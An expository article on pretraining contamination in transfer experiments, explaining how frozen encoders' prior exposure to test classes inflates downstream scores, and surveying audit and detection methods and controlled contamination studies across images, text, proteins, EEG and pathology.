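# Pretraining contamination in transfer experiments: separating what a frozen encoder knows from what a new method adds

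## Stating what the transfer experiment is meant to show

In machine learning, transfer means taking a network trained on one body of data and using it for a task it was not trained for. First, in pretraining, a laboratory trains a large network on a very large dataset, often hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Later, a researcher, usually somewhere else, applies that network to a smaller task, called the downstream task, which may have only a handful of labelled examples. Pretraining contamination occurs when the pretraining data already contained what is supposed to be new in the downstream task. A good downstream score may then come from the pretraining, from whatever the researcher added, or from both, and the score alone cannot separate these contributions.

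Researchers reuse the encoder, which turns an input (an image, a sentence, a protein sequence, a recording of brain activity) into a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, called the input's features. Pretraining shapes the encoder so that similar inputs get vectors that lie close together. To freeze an encoder, the researcher leaves its weights unchanged and trains only what is added on top. Freezing saves computing time and makes the experiment easier to interpret, because the features stay fixed. Researchers do this with many kinds of data besides photographs. *Brain4FMs* (2026), a benchmark of models for electrical brain signals, uses frozen encoders to measure the pretrained features by themselves, and reports that training the encoder along with the classifier adds 3.26 points on average. The smallest addition to a frozen encoder is a probe, a simple classifier or regressor trained on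 its features.

### A classifier for new animals

Suppose the method under test is a new classifier that learns to recognize an animal species from five photographs. A researcher puts it on a frozen image encoder and tests it on ten species that were not used to develop the classifier, including zebras and otters. It identifies 90% of the test photographs correctly, and the paper reports transfer to unseen classes. But the encoder's pretraining set contained thousands of images of zebras and otters, so those species were new only to the classifier.

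The case is invented, but many real experiments like it use CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, reports better accuracy on the "novel classes" of eleven standard datasets, with gains above five points for several methods on satellite images. "Novel" here means only that the method was not trained on examples of those classes. The encoder may have seen them in pretraining, and in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) consider it almost certain that CLIP's training data overlap with commonly used datasets.

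Exposure means any such contact in pretraining, and it comes in degrees. If the pretraining set contained the test photographs or near-copies of them, there is item overlap. If it contained different photographs of zebras, there is structure overlap, because the encoder has seen the class but none of the test photographs. If it contained no zebras but many wildlife photographs from the same websites, there is only domain familiarity.

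### What exposure does to the score

Structure overlap helps few-example classifiers because they depend on how tightly each class's features cluster. The simplest such classifier averages the five feature vectors of each species and gives a new photograph the name of the species with the nearest average. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, model the features of a class as having spread σ² around a centre, so the average of n examples misses the centre with variance σ²/n. If σ² is halved, the average of five photographs is as accurate as the average of ten was before. Exposure during pretraining can reduce this spread. Kravets and colleagues trained small versions of CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with and without a group of bird classes. In two-dimensional maps of the features, photographs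 of one bird class clustered together when pretraining had included the birds, and were scattered among other classes when it had not.

Encoders trained on captions can also use the class name. Comparing a photograph with the encoded phrase "a photo of a zebra" requires no labelled examples and is called zero-shot classification. In the same model, a name counts as κ = σ²/τ² labelled photographs, where τ² measures how far the encoded name lies from the centre of its class. Bensaid and colleagues found that κ worked best at 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core-L, a stronger recent encoder. A "one-example" classifier on PE-Core-L that also uses the name therefore has the equivalent of nine labelled photographs, eight of which come from pretraining.

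So a score always belongs to a pair. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, makes this explicit for language models by writing a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the original model, and the datasets used for each. A shorter form is enough here: S(encoder, method), with the test held fixed and the pretraining data counted as part of the encoder. Belinkov also asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high or low, a question without an answer until there is something to compare it with. The natural comparison is the encoder-only baseline, the score of the same frozen encoder with the simplest possible classifier and without the method. The difference is the method gain:

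method gain = S(encoder, method) − S(encoder, baseline)

If nearest-average classification already labels 86% of the animal photographs correctly, the new classifier's 90% accuracy is a gain of only 4 points.

A comparison of methods can be far off when the encoder changes too. With one labelled image per class, Bensaid and colleagues' probe on PE-Core-L averages 87.1% over eleven datasets, eleven points above the best earlier result, which was 76.1% on CLIP. That gain cannot all be credited to the method, because the same probe on CLIP scores 71.1%, five points below the earlier best, and PE-Core-L reaches 83.8% with class names alone. Bensaid and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the encoder accounts for most of the performance.

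Exposure can confound such comparisons because pretraining data can raise the score through the encoder's features rather than through the method. Strictly, exposure is a confounder only if it also varies with the method. This can easily happen across papers, because new methods tend to be tested on new encoders, trained on different and often larger datasets. When both scores come from the same fixed encoder, exposure is the same for both, so its direct contribution cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Exposure still affects the size of the gain, because a method may add much where the features are poor and little where they are already good.

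### Two neighbours of the problem

Ordinary train-test leakage is a fault in the researcher's own data, as when test photographs slip into a classifier's training set. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines leakage more broadly, as information reserved for deployment that becomes available during development. It includes pretraining among the channels because using a pretrained model brings in the whole dataset it was trained on. In practice, though, a researcher can find ordinary leakage by comparing two folders and fix it by deleting files. Pretraining exposure occurs in someone else's dataset, and deleting duplicates does not remove it, since an encoder can learn about zebras just as well from other photographs of them. For example, the developers of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, collected web images that resembled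 those in a list of seed collections. According to Bensaid and colleagues, the list included the training images of Oxford Pets, a standard set of cat and dog breeds. The developers then removed near-copies of benchmark *test* images, which guards against item overlap but leaves a great deal of structure overlap.

The other nearby effect is the general benefit of pretraining, which is legitimate and is the reason people use these encoders. An encoder that has learned about fur, legs and stripes from a thousand other animals should help with an animal it has never seen. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) measures a broad benefit like this in chemistry. It freezes an encoder for molecules, fits the same simple classifier on its features before and after pretraining, and finds the pretrained features far better than those of a randomly initialised network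 with the same design. They still do not beat a Morgan fingerprint, an old rule-based description of a molecule's parts, so a random network is an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with random weights also combines the general benefit with the effect of any exposure to the target class. To separate the two, we need to know whether the advantage would remain if the zebras were removed from the pretraining set and everything else were kept.

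### Two ways to misplace the credit

The more common error is to credit the method with what the encoder already contained. Kravets and colleagues tested for this error in thirteen few-example methods for CLIP, using seven datasets that included dogs, birds, cars and aircraft. For each dataset, they first applied unlearning, a procedure that weakens the network weights most specific to the chosen classes while sparing those that matter elsewhere. Accuracy on other datasets fell by about three points or less. They then ran the methods again. CoOp, which uses the labelled examples to tune the text prompt that goes with each class name, averaged 71.4% on the original CLIP but 15.3% after unlearning. Most of the 71.4% therefore reflected what CLIP already knew rather than how well CoOp learns new classes from examples.

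The standard "base-to-novel" test, in which a method trains on half the classes of a dataset and is tested on the other half, gives an even plainer example. Bensaid and colleagues' probe uses the encoder's zero-shot predictions unchanged for the novel half. On PE-Core-L this gives 88.9% on novel classes, against 81.8% for the best earlier method they list. A method can therefore lead the table for unseen classes without improving on the encoder's own predictions for them.

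The opposite error is to credit the encoder with what the method did, and it has two forms. In one, a reader who has learned about contamination attributes every good result to pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) provide evidence against doing this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They studied methods that train on some styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and are tested on another, such as sketches. They sorted the test images by how closely the pretrained encoder had matched each one to its correct label before any further training. On the poorly matched images, the encoder alone scored 48.1%, plain fine-tuning 47.0%, and the best single method, CLIPood, 57.1%. CLIPood scored 84.7% on the well-matched images, so pretraining matters a great deal, but stored knowledge alone can't easily explain its ten-point lead over plain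 fine-tuning on the poorly matched ones. However, these methods adjust the encoder instead of freezing it, and a poor match shows only that the encoder learned an image badly, not that its training data lacked such images.

It is better to test for pretraining contamination than to assume it. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, Islam (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, write the weights that a frozen object detector uses to recognise new bird species, cat breeds, cars and aircraft from five images per class. The agent may have known from its own pretraining what these classes look like, but hiding the class names and pictures from it changed the score by at most 3.7 points on any of the four sets, with no clear direction. The test used three random seeds and its error bars are wide, so it rules out a large effect better than a small one. It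 also covers only the agent's pretraining. The detector is built on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and hiding names from the agent does not affect what DINOv3 learned. A separate classifier on DINOv3's features averaged 71.2, compared with 41.6 for the agent's edit, though the classifier's variant was chosen on the test images.

The other form of this error comes from an experiment with too little room to show an effect, not from bad reasoning. With accuracy in percent, the method gain cannot exceed 100 − S(encoder, baseline). On the well-matched images of PACS, one of the datasets that Teterwak and colleagues used, the encoder alone scores 98.5% and CLIPood scores 97.7%. On the poorly matched images, the encoder scores 81.4% and CLIPood 87.2%. A researcher who tested only on the first group would have concluded that the method did not help.

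Pretraining exposure can also hide a difference between methods when accuracy is well below the ceiling. On the original CLIP, Kravets and colleagues' own method, SEPRES, led a rival, CLIPLora, by half a point (75.4% against 74.9%). On the unlearned CLIP it led by 37 points (56.4% against 19.2%). The 37-point lead probably overstates the difference, because unlearning a class is not the same as never having trained on it, and some methods may recover what unlearning leaves behind. In small networks trained from scratch without the test classes, SEPRES led CLIPLora by about 5 points on dogs, 8 on birds and 10 on vehicles, roughly half its lead in the matching unlearned networks. Those networks were weak because they were trained only on ImageNet, but SEPRES's lead in them was still much larger than on the original CLIP.

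### Three claims that need different evidence

How much pretraining contamination matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from the experiment. Three conclusions are common, and papers shift between them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Item overlap | Structure overlap | Domain familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This system works on this task | S(encoder, method) on fresh items like those in actual use | Inflates the score | Harmless if users bring the same classes | Harmless if users' data come from the same source |
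| This method improves on that one | Both methods on the same encoder with the same examples | Can hide or distort the gain | Can hide or distort the gain | Can limit the gain to familiar domains |
| This system generalizes to things never seen | Test structures absent from the training of both method and encoder | Fatal | Fatal for claims about new classes | Fatal for claims about new domains |

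For the first claim, exposure during pretraining is often an advantage. Mucsányi and colleagues note that a face recognition system trained on everyone in the world would never have to generalize to a stranger, and its users would be happy with it. Similarly, park staff who want to count zebras have no reason to mind that the encoder was pretrained on images of zebras, but they should mind if it was pretrained on the test photographs, because next year's photographs will be different.

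The second claim is about a difference, so both sides of the comparison must use the same encoder. Mucsányi and colleagues make the general point that methods using different resources cannot be compared fairly, and a stronger encoder is a large resource. *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models* meets this standard when it adds its correction to an earlier method, CoCoOp, which raises average accuracy across ten datasets from 65.74% to 66.78%. This gain is valid whether or not CLIP saw the classes in pretraining, but exposure limits how far the result generalizes. PromptSRC scores slightly below CLIPLora on the original CLIP and slightly above it on the unlearned one, so a ranking from one encoder may not hold on another with a different history.

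Only the third claim requires that the encoder was not trained on the test structures, and this requirement is strict. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) gave the reason in *Zero-Shot Learning*: "image feature extraction is a part of the training procedure". A class that was used to train the encoder has been used to train the system, even if someone else did the training, so they redrew the standard test splits to exclude such classes. A paper that calls a class "unseen" therefore needs to say whether it was unseen by the classifier alone or also by the encoder. It is easy to keep a class out of the classifier's training data, but checking whether the encoder was trained on it means investigating someone else's data.

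The animal experiment supports a claim of the second kind. On this encoder, whose pretraining data included the ten species, the new classifier is 4 percentage points more accurate than nearest-average classification given the same five examples. This is a respectable result, but the experiment has not tested whether the classifier transfers to unseen species.

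## Finding out what the encoder has already seen

In the animal experiment, the overlap between the encoder's pretraining data and the test species was given. In a real experiment, the researcher has to search for it, which is called an audit. It helps to decide beforehand what kind of overlap to look for, because a search that is good at finding copied photographs will miss a zebra photographed on a different day.

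### Six levels of exposure

Suppose one test item is a photograph of a zebra at a waterhole. The table lists what the pretraining data might have contained, from strongest exposure to weakest.

| Level | In the pretraining data | How an auditor looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled items | The same photograph, with the word "zebra" | File hashes or record identifiers, then the training code |
| Unlabelled items | The same photograph alone | File hashes or record identifiers |
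| Near-copies | The photograph cropped, resized or recompressed | Perceptual hashes, nearest neighbours among feature vectors |
| Semantic duplicates | The same content in another form, such as the next frame from the same camera | Nearest neighbours, then inspection by eye |
| Classes or structures | Other photographs of zebras | Class lists, caption search, homology search for proteins |
| Domain | Wildlife photographs without zebras | Descriptions of the source datasets |

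Labelled items, unlabelled items and near-copies are all item overlap. Classes correspond to structure overlap, and the last row corresponds to domain familiarity. For example, a forecasting model trained on many electricity series has domain familiarity when it is applied to a new one. Semantic duplicates, such as a reworded exam question, fall between item overlap and structure overlap.

The order reflects how directly the pretraining data could supply the answer, but measured effects may not follow it. A near-copy captioned "zebra" may reveal more about the label than an exact copy captioned with a serial number. An audit should therefore record separately whether the items came with labels.

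### Whether unlabelled exposure counts

Many encoders learn without the downstream task's labels, so a common defence against the charge of contamination is that pretraining never included the answers. Bernhofer and Rost (2022) make this argument in *TMbed*. They used frozen features from ProtT5, a protein language model trained to fill in masked parts of amino-acid sequences. On these features they trained a small network to predict which stretches of a protein lie inside a cell membrane. They acknowledge that ProtT5's pretraining data included every protein in their test set, but argue that no annotations could leak because those data contained no annotations of membrane segments.

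That is correct, but it leaves open whether ProtT5 produces better features for proteins from its pretraining data than for others. Bernhofer and Rost claim that nobody needs to check this, but acknowledge that they have no data for or against that claim. As a fallback, they argue that most proteins people will give to TMbed over the next five years are also in the pretraining data, so the test conditions match the conditions of use. This is a good defence of the claim that TMbed works on its task, but it doesn't support a claim about proteins that are new to ProtT5. A further test on newly published protein structures doesn't support such a claim either, because a protein's sequence is often in the databases for years before anyone determines its structure. For that test, Bernhofer and Rost removed relatives of the proteins used to train TMbed and its closest rival, but not relatives of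 those used to train ProtT5.

In *UDSMProt*, Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how exposure to unlabelled test proteins affects the prediction of enzyme classes. One of their networks received, along with each sequence, a profile of the amino acids that occur at each position in the protein's evolutionary relatives. They computed one set of profiles from the whole Swiss-Prot database, including the test proteins, and another from the training data only. The full-database profiles gave an accuracy 0.01 higher in four of six comparisons, equal in one and 0.01 lower in one. Strodthoff and colleagues still warn that computing profiles from the full database systematically leads to overestimates of how well a model generalizes.

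They also report a result for a neural encoder, which is much more complex than a profile. When they split the proteins at random, leaving close relatives of the held-out proteins in the pretraining data, their language model predicted the next amino acid correctly 40.9% of the time. When they held out whole clusters of relatives, the figure was 24.4%. This large difference in pretraining had no measurable effect on the enzyme classifier. However, they retrained the encoder for the enzyme task, which may have erased a difference that a frozen encoder would have kept.

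In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) tested this question directly on text. From each of 25 classification datasets, Dubey drew a labelled training set of 50 or 100 texts, a test set of 50 to 500 texts, and an unlabelled "extra" set the same size as the test set. Dubey further pretrained one copy of BERT or GPT-2 on the extra texts, further pretrained a second copy on the test texts without their labels, and left a third unchanged. Dubey then trained all three on the same labelled texts and evaluated them on the same test set. Dubey repeated the draw 20 to 100 times per dataset and evaluated 81,000 trained models in all.

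Additional pretraining on the extra texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and the sample sizes. Using the test texts instead changed the result by between −0.39 and +0.48 points, with no pattern. Averaged over the settings, 12 datasets showed a slight gain and 13 a slight loss, all smaller than one point. Dubey also found no advantage from the test texts when overtraining GPT-2 on the texts, or when pretraining a larger model, Mistral 7B, on prompts made from them. The repeated draws were essential because with one draw per dataset, which is often all that a benchmark offers, there was a 47% chance of finding an apparently significant bias in either direction.

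So pretraining on the unlabelled test texts was no better than pretraining on other texts from the same source, but pretraining on either was several points better than on neither. The gain came from familiarity with the domain, and seeing the test items themselves added nothing measurable. Dubey points out that if one model's pretraining data included a benchmark's texts and another's did not, the first may lead on that benchmark without being any better elsewhere.

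The experiment covers only a short additional round of pretraining on at most 500 texts, whereas a large encoder's original pretraining may include the same item many times. Dubey also trained the models further on the labelled examples, except in the Mistral runs, and did not test frozen features. Still, for someone using a frozen encoder, the results suggest that item overlap is less of a concern when the labels were missing. They don't suggest the same for structure overlap, because the extra texts came from the same classes as the test texts.

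### Corpus overlap and domain overlap in brain recordings

In *NeurDuo-EEG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited these kinds of exposure separately. They built an encoder for EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and compared it with six earlier pretrained models on five datasets. They then checked the pretraining data of all seven models against each dataset. They define corpus overlap as the presence of the test dataset itself in the pretraining data. Domain overlap means that the pretraining data contain a different dataset with the same recording set-up and the same kind of patient. They consider domain overlap a real advantage, but a normal part of pretraining and not leakage.

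Corpus overlap turned up in two of the 35 combinations. LaBraM's pretraining data included KaggleERN, a dataset of brain responses to errors. LaBraM was pretrained without labels, so its training most likely included the ten test subjects' signals but not their labels. The overlap was worse for BIOT. Its developers list CHB-MIT, a seizure dataset, among their pretraining data, but the list doesn't show which patients were included or whether labels were used. Wang and colleagues found from the released training script that the seizure labels were used in training, and that 20 of the 24 patient folders in the new test had been training folders for BIOT. Those 20 folders held 87.1% of the test segments with seizures.

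Neither model did especially well on the data it had been pretrained on. On KaggleERN, LaBraM reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.546, where 0.5 is chance, while a linear classifier with no pretraining reached 0.623. On seizures, BIOT scored 0.208 on a precision–recall measure whose chance level is 0.0046. That was the best result among the six earlier pretrained models but below the 0.285 of another classical method. These results don't show that the exposure had no effect, because the models also differ in size, design and the rest of their pretraining data, and Wang and colleagues retrained every encoder for each task. A fair test would compare two versions of one model, one pretrained with the dataset and one without it. An overlap-free version exists for BIOT but not for LaBraM, and Wang and colleagues used a single version of BIOT for all five tasks.

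Corpus overlap is item overlap at the scale of a whole dataset. Domain overlap, as the paper uses the term, is broader than domain familiarity because it also covers data containing the structure under test. A second collection of seizure recordings, for example, would count only as domain overlap. The paper's own encoder has domain overlap with the seizure dataset, on which it outperforms all the others by a wide margin. This lead is therefore poor evidence that the encoder could recognize a kind of brain activity missing from its pretraining data.

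### Matching names, words and files

An audit starts with the encoder's documentation, from which the researcher records the exact version and every pretraining dataset. The version matters because one name may cover several versions trained on different data, as with BIOT. If the pretraining data had class labels, the researcher may only need to compare the pretraining class names with the test class names, as Xian and colleagues did when they redrew the zero-shot test splits. If the data had captions, the researcher searches them for each class name, along with its synonyms, plurals and scientific names, and counts the matches.

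CLIP's captions are not public, but *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the developers collected them. They gathered 400 million pairs of images and texts by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 terms, with up to 20,000 pairs per term. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes. The developers therefore searched by name for zebras, otters and every ImageNet class. A search term does not guarantee a match, but a claim that CLIP's training data contained no images of a common animal needs strong evidence.

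For texts, the usual search looks for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. The auditor converts the test items and the pretraining data to lowercase, strips punctuation, and flags every test item that shares a run of the chosen length with the data. Short runs produce false matches on stock phrases, while long runs miss copies with a few changed words. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that two well-known analyses, of GPT-3's training data and of the web collection C4, used different lengths and clean-up rules, so their results are not directly comparable. Braun also cites work in which paraphrased test items escaped n-gram matching and still raised scores.

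For images, the simplest search compares hashes, short codes computed from the files. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash encodes the coarse pattern of light and dark, so it usually still matches after resizing and recompression, though a heavy crop can prevent a match.

### Near-copies in CLIP's training data

To find altered copies, Radford and colleagues used a neural network as the detector. Their procedure dates from 2021 and is still a good model for developers who can search their own data:

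1. Run the detector on every test image and find the most similar images in the pretraining data.
2. Look at the matched pairs for each test dataset and set a similarity threshold above which nearly all of them are true duplicates.
3. Put the test images above the threshold in a subset called Overlap and the rest in one called Clean. The full test set is called All.
4. Measure the encoder's accuracy on each, and take All − Clean as the amount by which the duplicates raised the published score.

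If a share q of the test images is in Overlap, the accuracy on All is the weighted average of the other two, so

All − Clean = q × (Overlap − Clean)

A small q therefore keeps the inflation small, however much the encoder has memorized. Across 35 datasets, Radford and colleagues found a median overlap of 2.2%. With that overlap, even a 20-point advantage on the duplicates would raise the overall score by only 0.44 points. The highest overlap was 21.5%, on Country211, where the task is to identify the country in which a photograph was taken. The duplicates raised that score by only 0.2 points, which implies an advantage of about one point on them. Their captions often did not mention the place, so the encoder had often seen the photograph without the relevant label.

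The procedure has two weak points. Nobody can check how many duplicates the detector missed among 400 million images, and the images in Overlap may be easier or harder than those in Clean for reasons unrelated to exposure. In one video dataset, for example, many of the "duplicates" were plain black frames, which no encoder could classify.

More important for transfer experiments, the procedure looks only for near-copies, so it misses structure overlap. Removing near-copies from DINOv2's data had the same limitation. CLIP's item overlap of 2.2% is compatible with exposure to nearly every test class, which the list of search terms suggests. The low figure is good evidence that CLIP did not memorize its test images, but it is not evidence that the classes were new to it.

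### Relatives of a protein

With proteins, an auditor searches for homologues, proteins that descend from a common ancestor and often share a structure or function. The auditor must decide how distant a relative still counts. Search programs align two sequences and report the percentage of aligned amino acids that are identical and how much of each sequence the alignment covers. Many also give an E-value, the number of equally good matches to expect by chance in a database of that size.

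Bernhofer and Rost, for example, wanted no two membrane proteins in their data to share more than 20% identity over an alignment covering at least 40% of the shorter sequence. They used MMseqs2 to enforce this, but a reviewer still found homologues. A second pass with CD-HIT at the same 20% limit removed 235 more proteins. A single search that finds no homologues is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

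The choice of identity threshold can change the result a great deal. Strodthoff and colleagues trained a network on sequences alone to predict the main class of an enzyme. Its accuracy was 0.71 with clusters formed at 50% identity and 0.38 at the stricter 40%. The stricter dataset also had fewer than half as many training proteins, which accounts for part of the drop.

Both teams searched their own classifiers' training data for relatives of the test data. To audit an encoder, a researcher has to run the same search against the encoder's pretraining database. The search is hardly necessary for ProtT5, because Bernhofer and Rost report that its database contains all of their test proteins.

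### Tracing patients and hospitals

Two medical images can look quite different and still come from the same patient, so the best evidence is often in the records. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, audited systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Most of the slides in this field come from one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Each slide in it has a barcode that identifies the hospital, the patient and the slide. By matching barcodes between eight training sets and four benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues could compute

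patient overlap = (test patients who also occur in the training data) / (all test patients)

and the same ratio for hospitals. The training half of a dataset called WSI-Bench contains 92.3% of the patients in the benchmark SlideBench-VQA-TCGA and 100% of those in another, WSI-VQA. It even contains 83.1% of the patients in WSI-Bench's own test half. The creators of WSI-VQA did keep patients apart, and their training and test sets have none in common. Yet every hospital in the test set also supplied training slides.

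Shared hospitals can matter because each laboratory stains and scans tissue in its own way. Zhang and colleagues trained simple probes on the frozen features of two pathology encoders, CONCH and TITAN. The probes identified the hospital with an area under the ROC curve of 0.955 for CONCH and 0.980 for TITAN. They also identified the correct patient 14.0% and 20.3% of the time, respectively, which is 45 and 65 times the chance rate.

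Such probes seem doubtful as a way to detect contamination when an encoder's pretraining data are secret, although Zhang and colleagues suggest using them for this. An encoder may well pick up a hospital's staining without having trained on its slides, and they themselves attribute the similarity between slides from one hospital to the slides, not to any particular encoder. A successful probe usefully shows that a classifier could exploit the hospital's signature, but it does not show where the encoder learned to represent it.

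They also tried to measure how much the overlap raises scores. One published system, WSI-LLaVA, answered questions about patients from its training data (leaked cases) 3.4 to 7.5 points more accurately than questions about other patients (clean cases). It is plausible that overlap raises scores, but the clean groups are very small. The 7.5-point gap compares 78 leaked cases with 14 clean ones, and one more correct answer among the 14 would have almost eliminated it. In the largest group, the gap is 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 7. Zhang and colleagues also describe the four groups as independent, but one of them is contained in another.

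In systems with a frozen encoder, a language model learns to answer questions about the encoder's features, and the barcode audit covers only the data for this later stage. The encoders' own pretraining data are mostly undisclosed, so their overlap with the benchmarks remains unknown. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark, CleanSlide, which has the same gap. It separates training and test slides by both patient and hospital, which protects a system trained on CleanSlide from leakage within the benchmark. But the test slides come from the same public archive, and an encoder pretrained on that archive may already have been trained on them.

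### Testing for exposure without the data

When developers release a model but not its training data, an auditor can only look for traces of the data in the model's behavior. Most tests for this are designed for models that assign probabilities to text. Likelihood tests check whether a model assigns a suspiciously high probability to a test item. One of them, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the item's least likely words, on the theory that a text from the training data contains few words that the model rates as very unlikely. A related approach gives the model the beginning of an item and checks whether it can produce the rest.

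In Braun's review of this work, likelihood tests do barely better than chance when the texts inside and outside the training data come from the same distribution. Some studies that reported success compared older texts with newer ones, which a classifier with no access to the model can often tell apart by topic and style.

Exchangeability tests rest on firmer ground. The examples in a benchmark usually have no natural order, so a model that never trained on the benchmark file should find the published order no more probable than a shuffled one. The auditor computes the log-likelihood of the published order and of N random orders, and then

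p = (1 + number of random orders at least as likely as the published one) / (N + 1)

A very small p suggests that the model learned from the file. The test misses benchmarks that entered the training data in a different format, in paraphrase, or one item at a time. A positive result is also weak evidence that exposure raised scores. Dubey applied the test to a model pretrained on the unlabelled test texts of a news dataset and got p = 0.015, compared with 0.33 for a model pretrained on independent texts. The test detected real exposure, but it had not measurably raised accuracy.

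A frozen image encoder such as DINOv2 does not assign probabilities to its inputs, so neither kind of test applies to it. In principle, a probe could instead separate the encoder's features for suspect items from its features for items known to be new. Braun tried this with language models. The main difficulty is that the probe will use any difference between the two sets, so a person who reads only the texts must be unable to tell them apart. Most benchmarks have no such matching set. Even with a correction for the remaining differences, the method detected no contamination in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. Its one apparently significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty of the correction. If an image encoder's training data is secret, the entry for item overlap will therefore often have to be "unknown", but the developers'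 description of the data may still settle whether the encoder has seen the classes.

### False alarms in a medical audit

Detectors also easily raise false alarms, as Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) show in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*. They used three public benchmarks to test four detectors on four models that answer questions about medical images. As a control, they added BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that is very unlikely to have trained on medical questions. If a detector also flags BLIP-2, it is probably responding to something other than exposure.

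Xu and colleagues used a detector to compare benchmark images with 1.85 million figures from medical articles, a collection that many developers use for pretraining. They set the threshold so that only 1% of the figures would be flagged when compared with the other figures. The detector flagged 19.8% of the images in a benchmark called SLAKE with one image encoder and 4.2% with a stricter one. It flagged at most 0.9% in another benchmark, VQA-RAD, and none of 2,000 paintings. When they inspected the 20 SLAKE images flagged with the stricter encoder, nearly all the matches were scans of the same type and from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one ambiguous case. Such matches can occur because chest X-rays of two different people can be closer together than two copies of an everyday photograph. The SLAKE results therefore reflect domain familiarity, meaning that the benchmark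 resembles the article figures, rather than item overlap.

The exchangeability test gave one convincing sign of contamination and one false alarm. On the benchmark PathVQA, p was 0.002 for the model LLaVA-OneVision, but it was also 0.0016 for BLIP-2, and both results disappeared when Xu and colleagues put the questions in an arbitrary order. PathVQA groups its questions by source slide, so neighbouring questions are related, and a model can assign the published order a higher probability without having seen it in training. On SLAKE, p was 0.0005 for Qwen2.5-VL, while BLIP-2 and a second control model showed no effect. The Qwen2.5-VL result held after the reordering check and a correction for the 27 comparisons in the audit.

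The other two detectors failed altogether. One looked for items that were much more predictable for one model than for the others, as measured by a variant of Min-K%. The other checked whether different models had the same 25 most predictable items, which might indicate shared training data. Both flagged BLIP-2 about as strongly as the medical models. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to differences in how the models assign probabilities. In a group of four or five, one model with unusually low scores pulls down the median, which makes the others appear to have been trained on the benchmark.

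Audits of image encoders can use the same two safeguards. A researcher can run the detector on an encoder trained before the test images existed, and can look at a sample of the flagged pairs before calling them copies.

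## Estimating how far exposure can raise a score

An audit can detect overlap but cannot measure how much it affects scores. To measure that, researchers deliberately add test data to the pretraining data, so they know which items the model was trained on and how often. Almost all of this work uses language models, because a text benchmark is easy to mix into a training corpus. The measured effects range from nothing to more than fifty points, and researchers can now explain much of that variation.

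### Memorizing and exploiting

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, ran an early controlled experiment. They pretrained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, on a mixture of Wikipedia and sentences from film reviews. Each review sentence carried its label, a number for how positive it was. Half of the test sentences went into the mixture ("seen") and half stayed out ("unseen"). Magar and Schwartz then fine-tuned the model on the task's ordinary training set and compared the two halves at two stages:

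memorization = accuracy at filling in the label, seen − unseen, before fine-tuning

exploitation = accuracy on the task, seen − unseen, after fine-tuning

With 200 copies of the review data in a small corpus of 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words), memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorization was still 15 points, but exploitation was below 1. When the copies came in the first third of pretraining, exploitation reached 17 points and was higher than memorization. Whether a model can reproduce a test label is therefore weak evidence of whether exposure raised its score.

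### Copies of a mathematics test

Many current benchmarks ask for a long written answer rather than a one-word label. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination of such benchmarks in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained dozens of models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text, using 20 training tokens per parameter. Each model's corpus contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set. The copies replaced web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

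Models trained on up to about 10 copies of the test problems solved hardly more of them than uncontaminated models did. At around 100 copies, accuracy rose sharply to near its maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, even though 100 copies made up only about 2% of the largest model's training data, compared with about 20% of the smallest model's.

The models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy stayed below 0.1% for every model they tested, with up to 316 copies. Models this small can barely solve such problems, so the experiment could not have shown much real learning.

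As with BERT, exposure had a measurable effect on the model well before it raised accuracy. A single copy made the test solutions far more predictable to most models. According to a fitted trend, an uncontaminated model could not match this with any amount of computing. That comparison is shaky because the trend extrapolates from five small model sizes, but the change in predictability was measured directly.

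Long answers are harder to reproduce from memory because one wrong token can make the rest wrong. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.99, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. The error rate also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it never does, and heavily contaminated models reproduced long solutions almost as well as short ones. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

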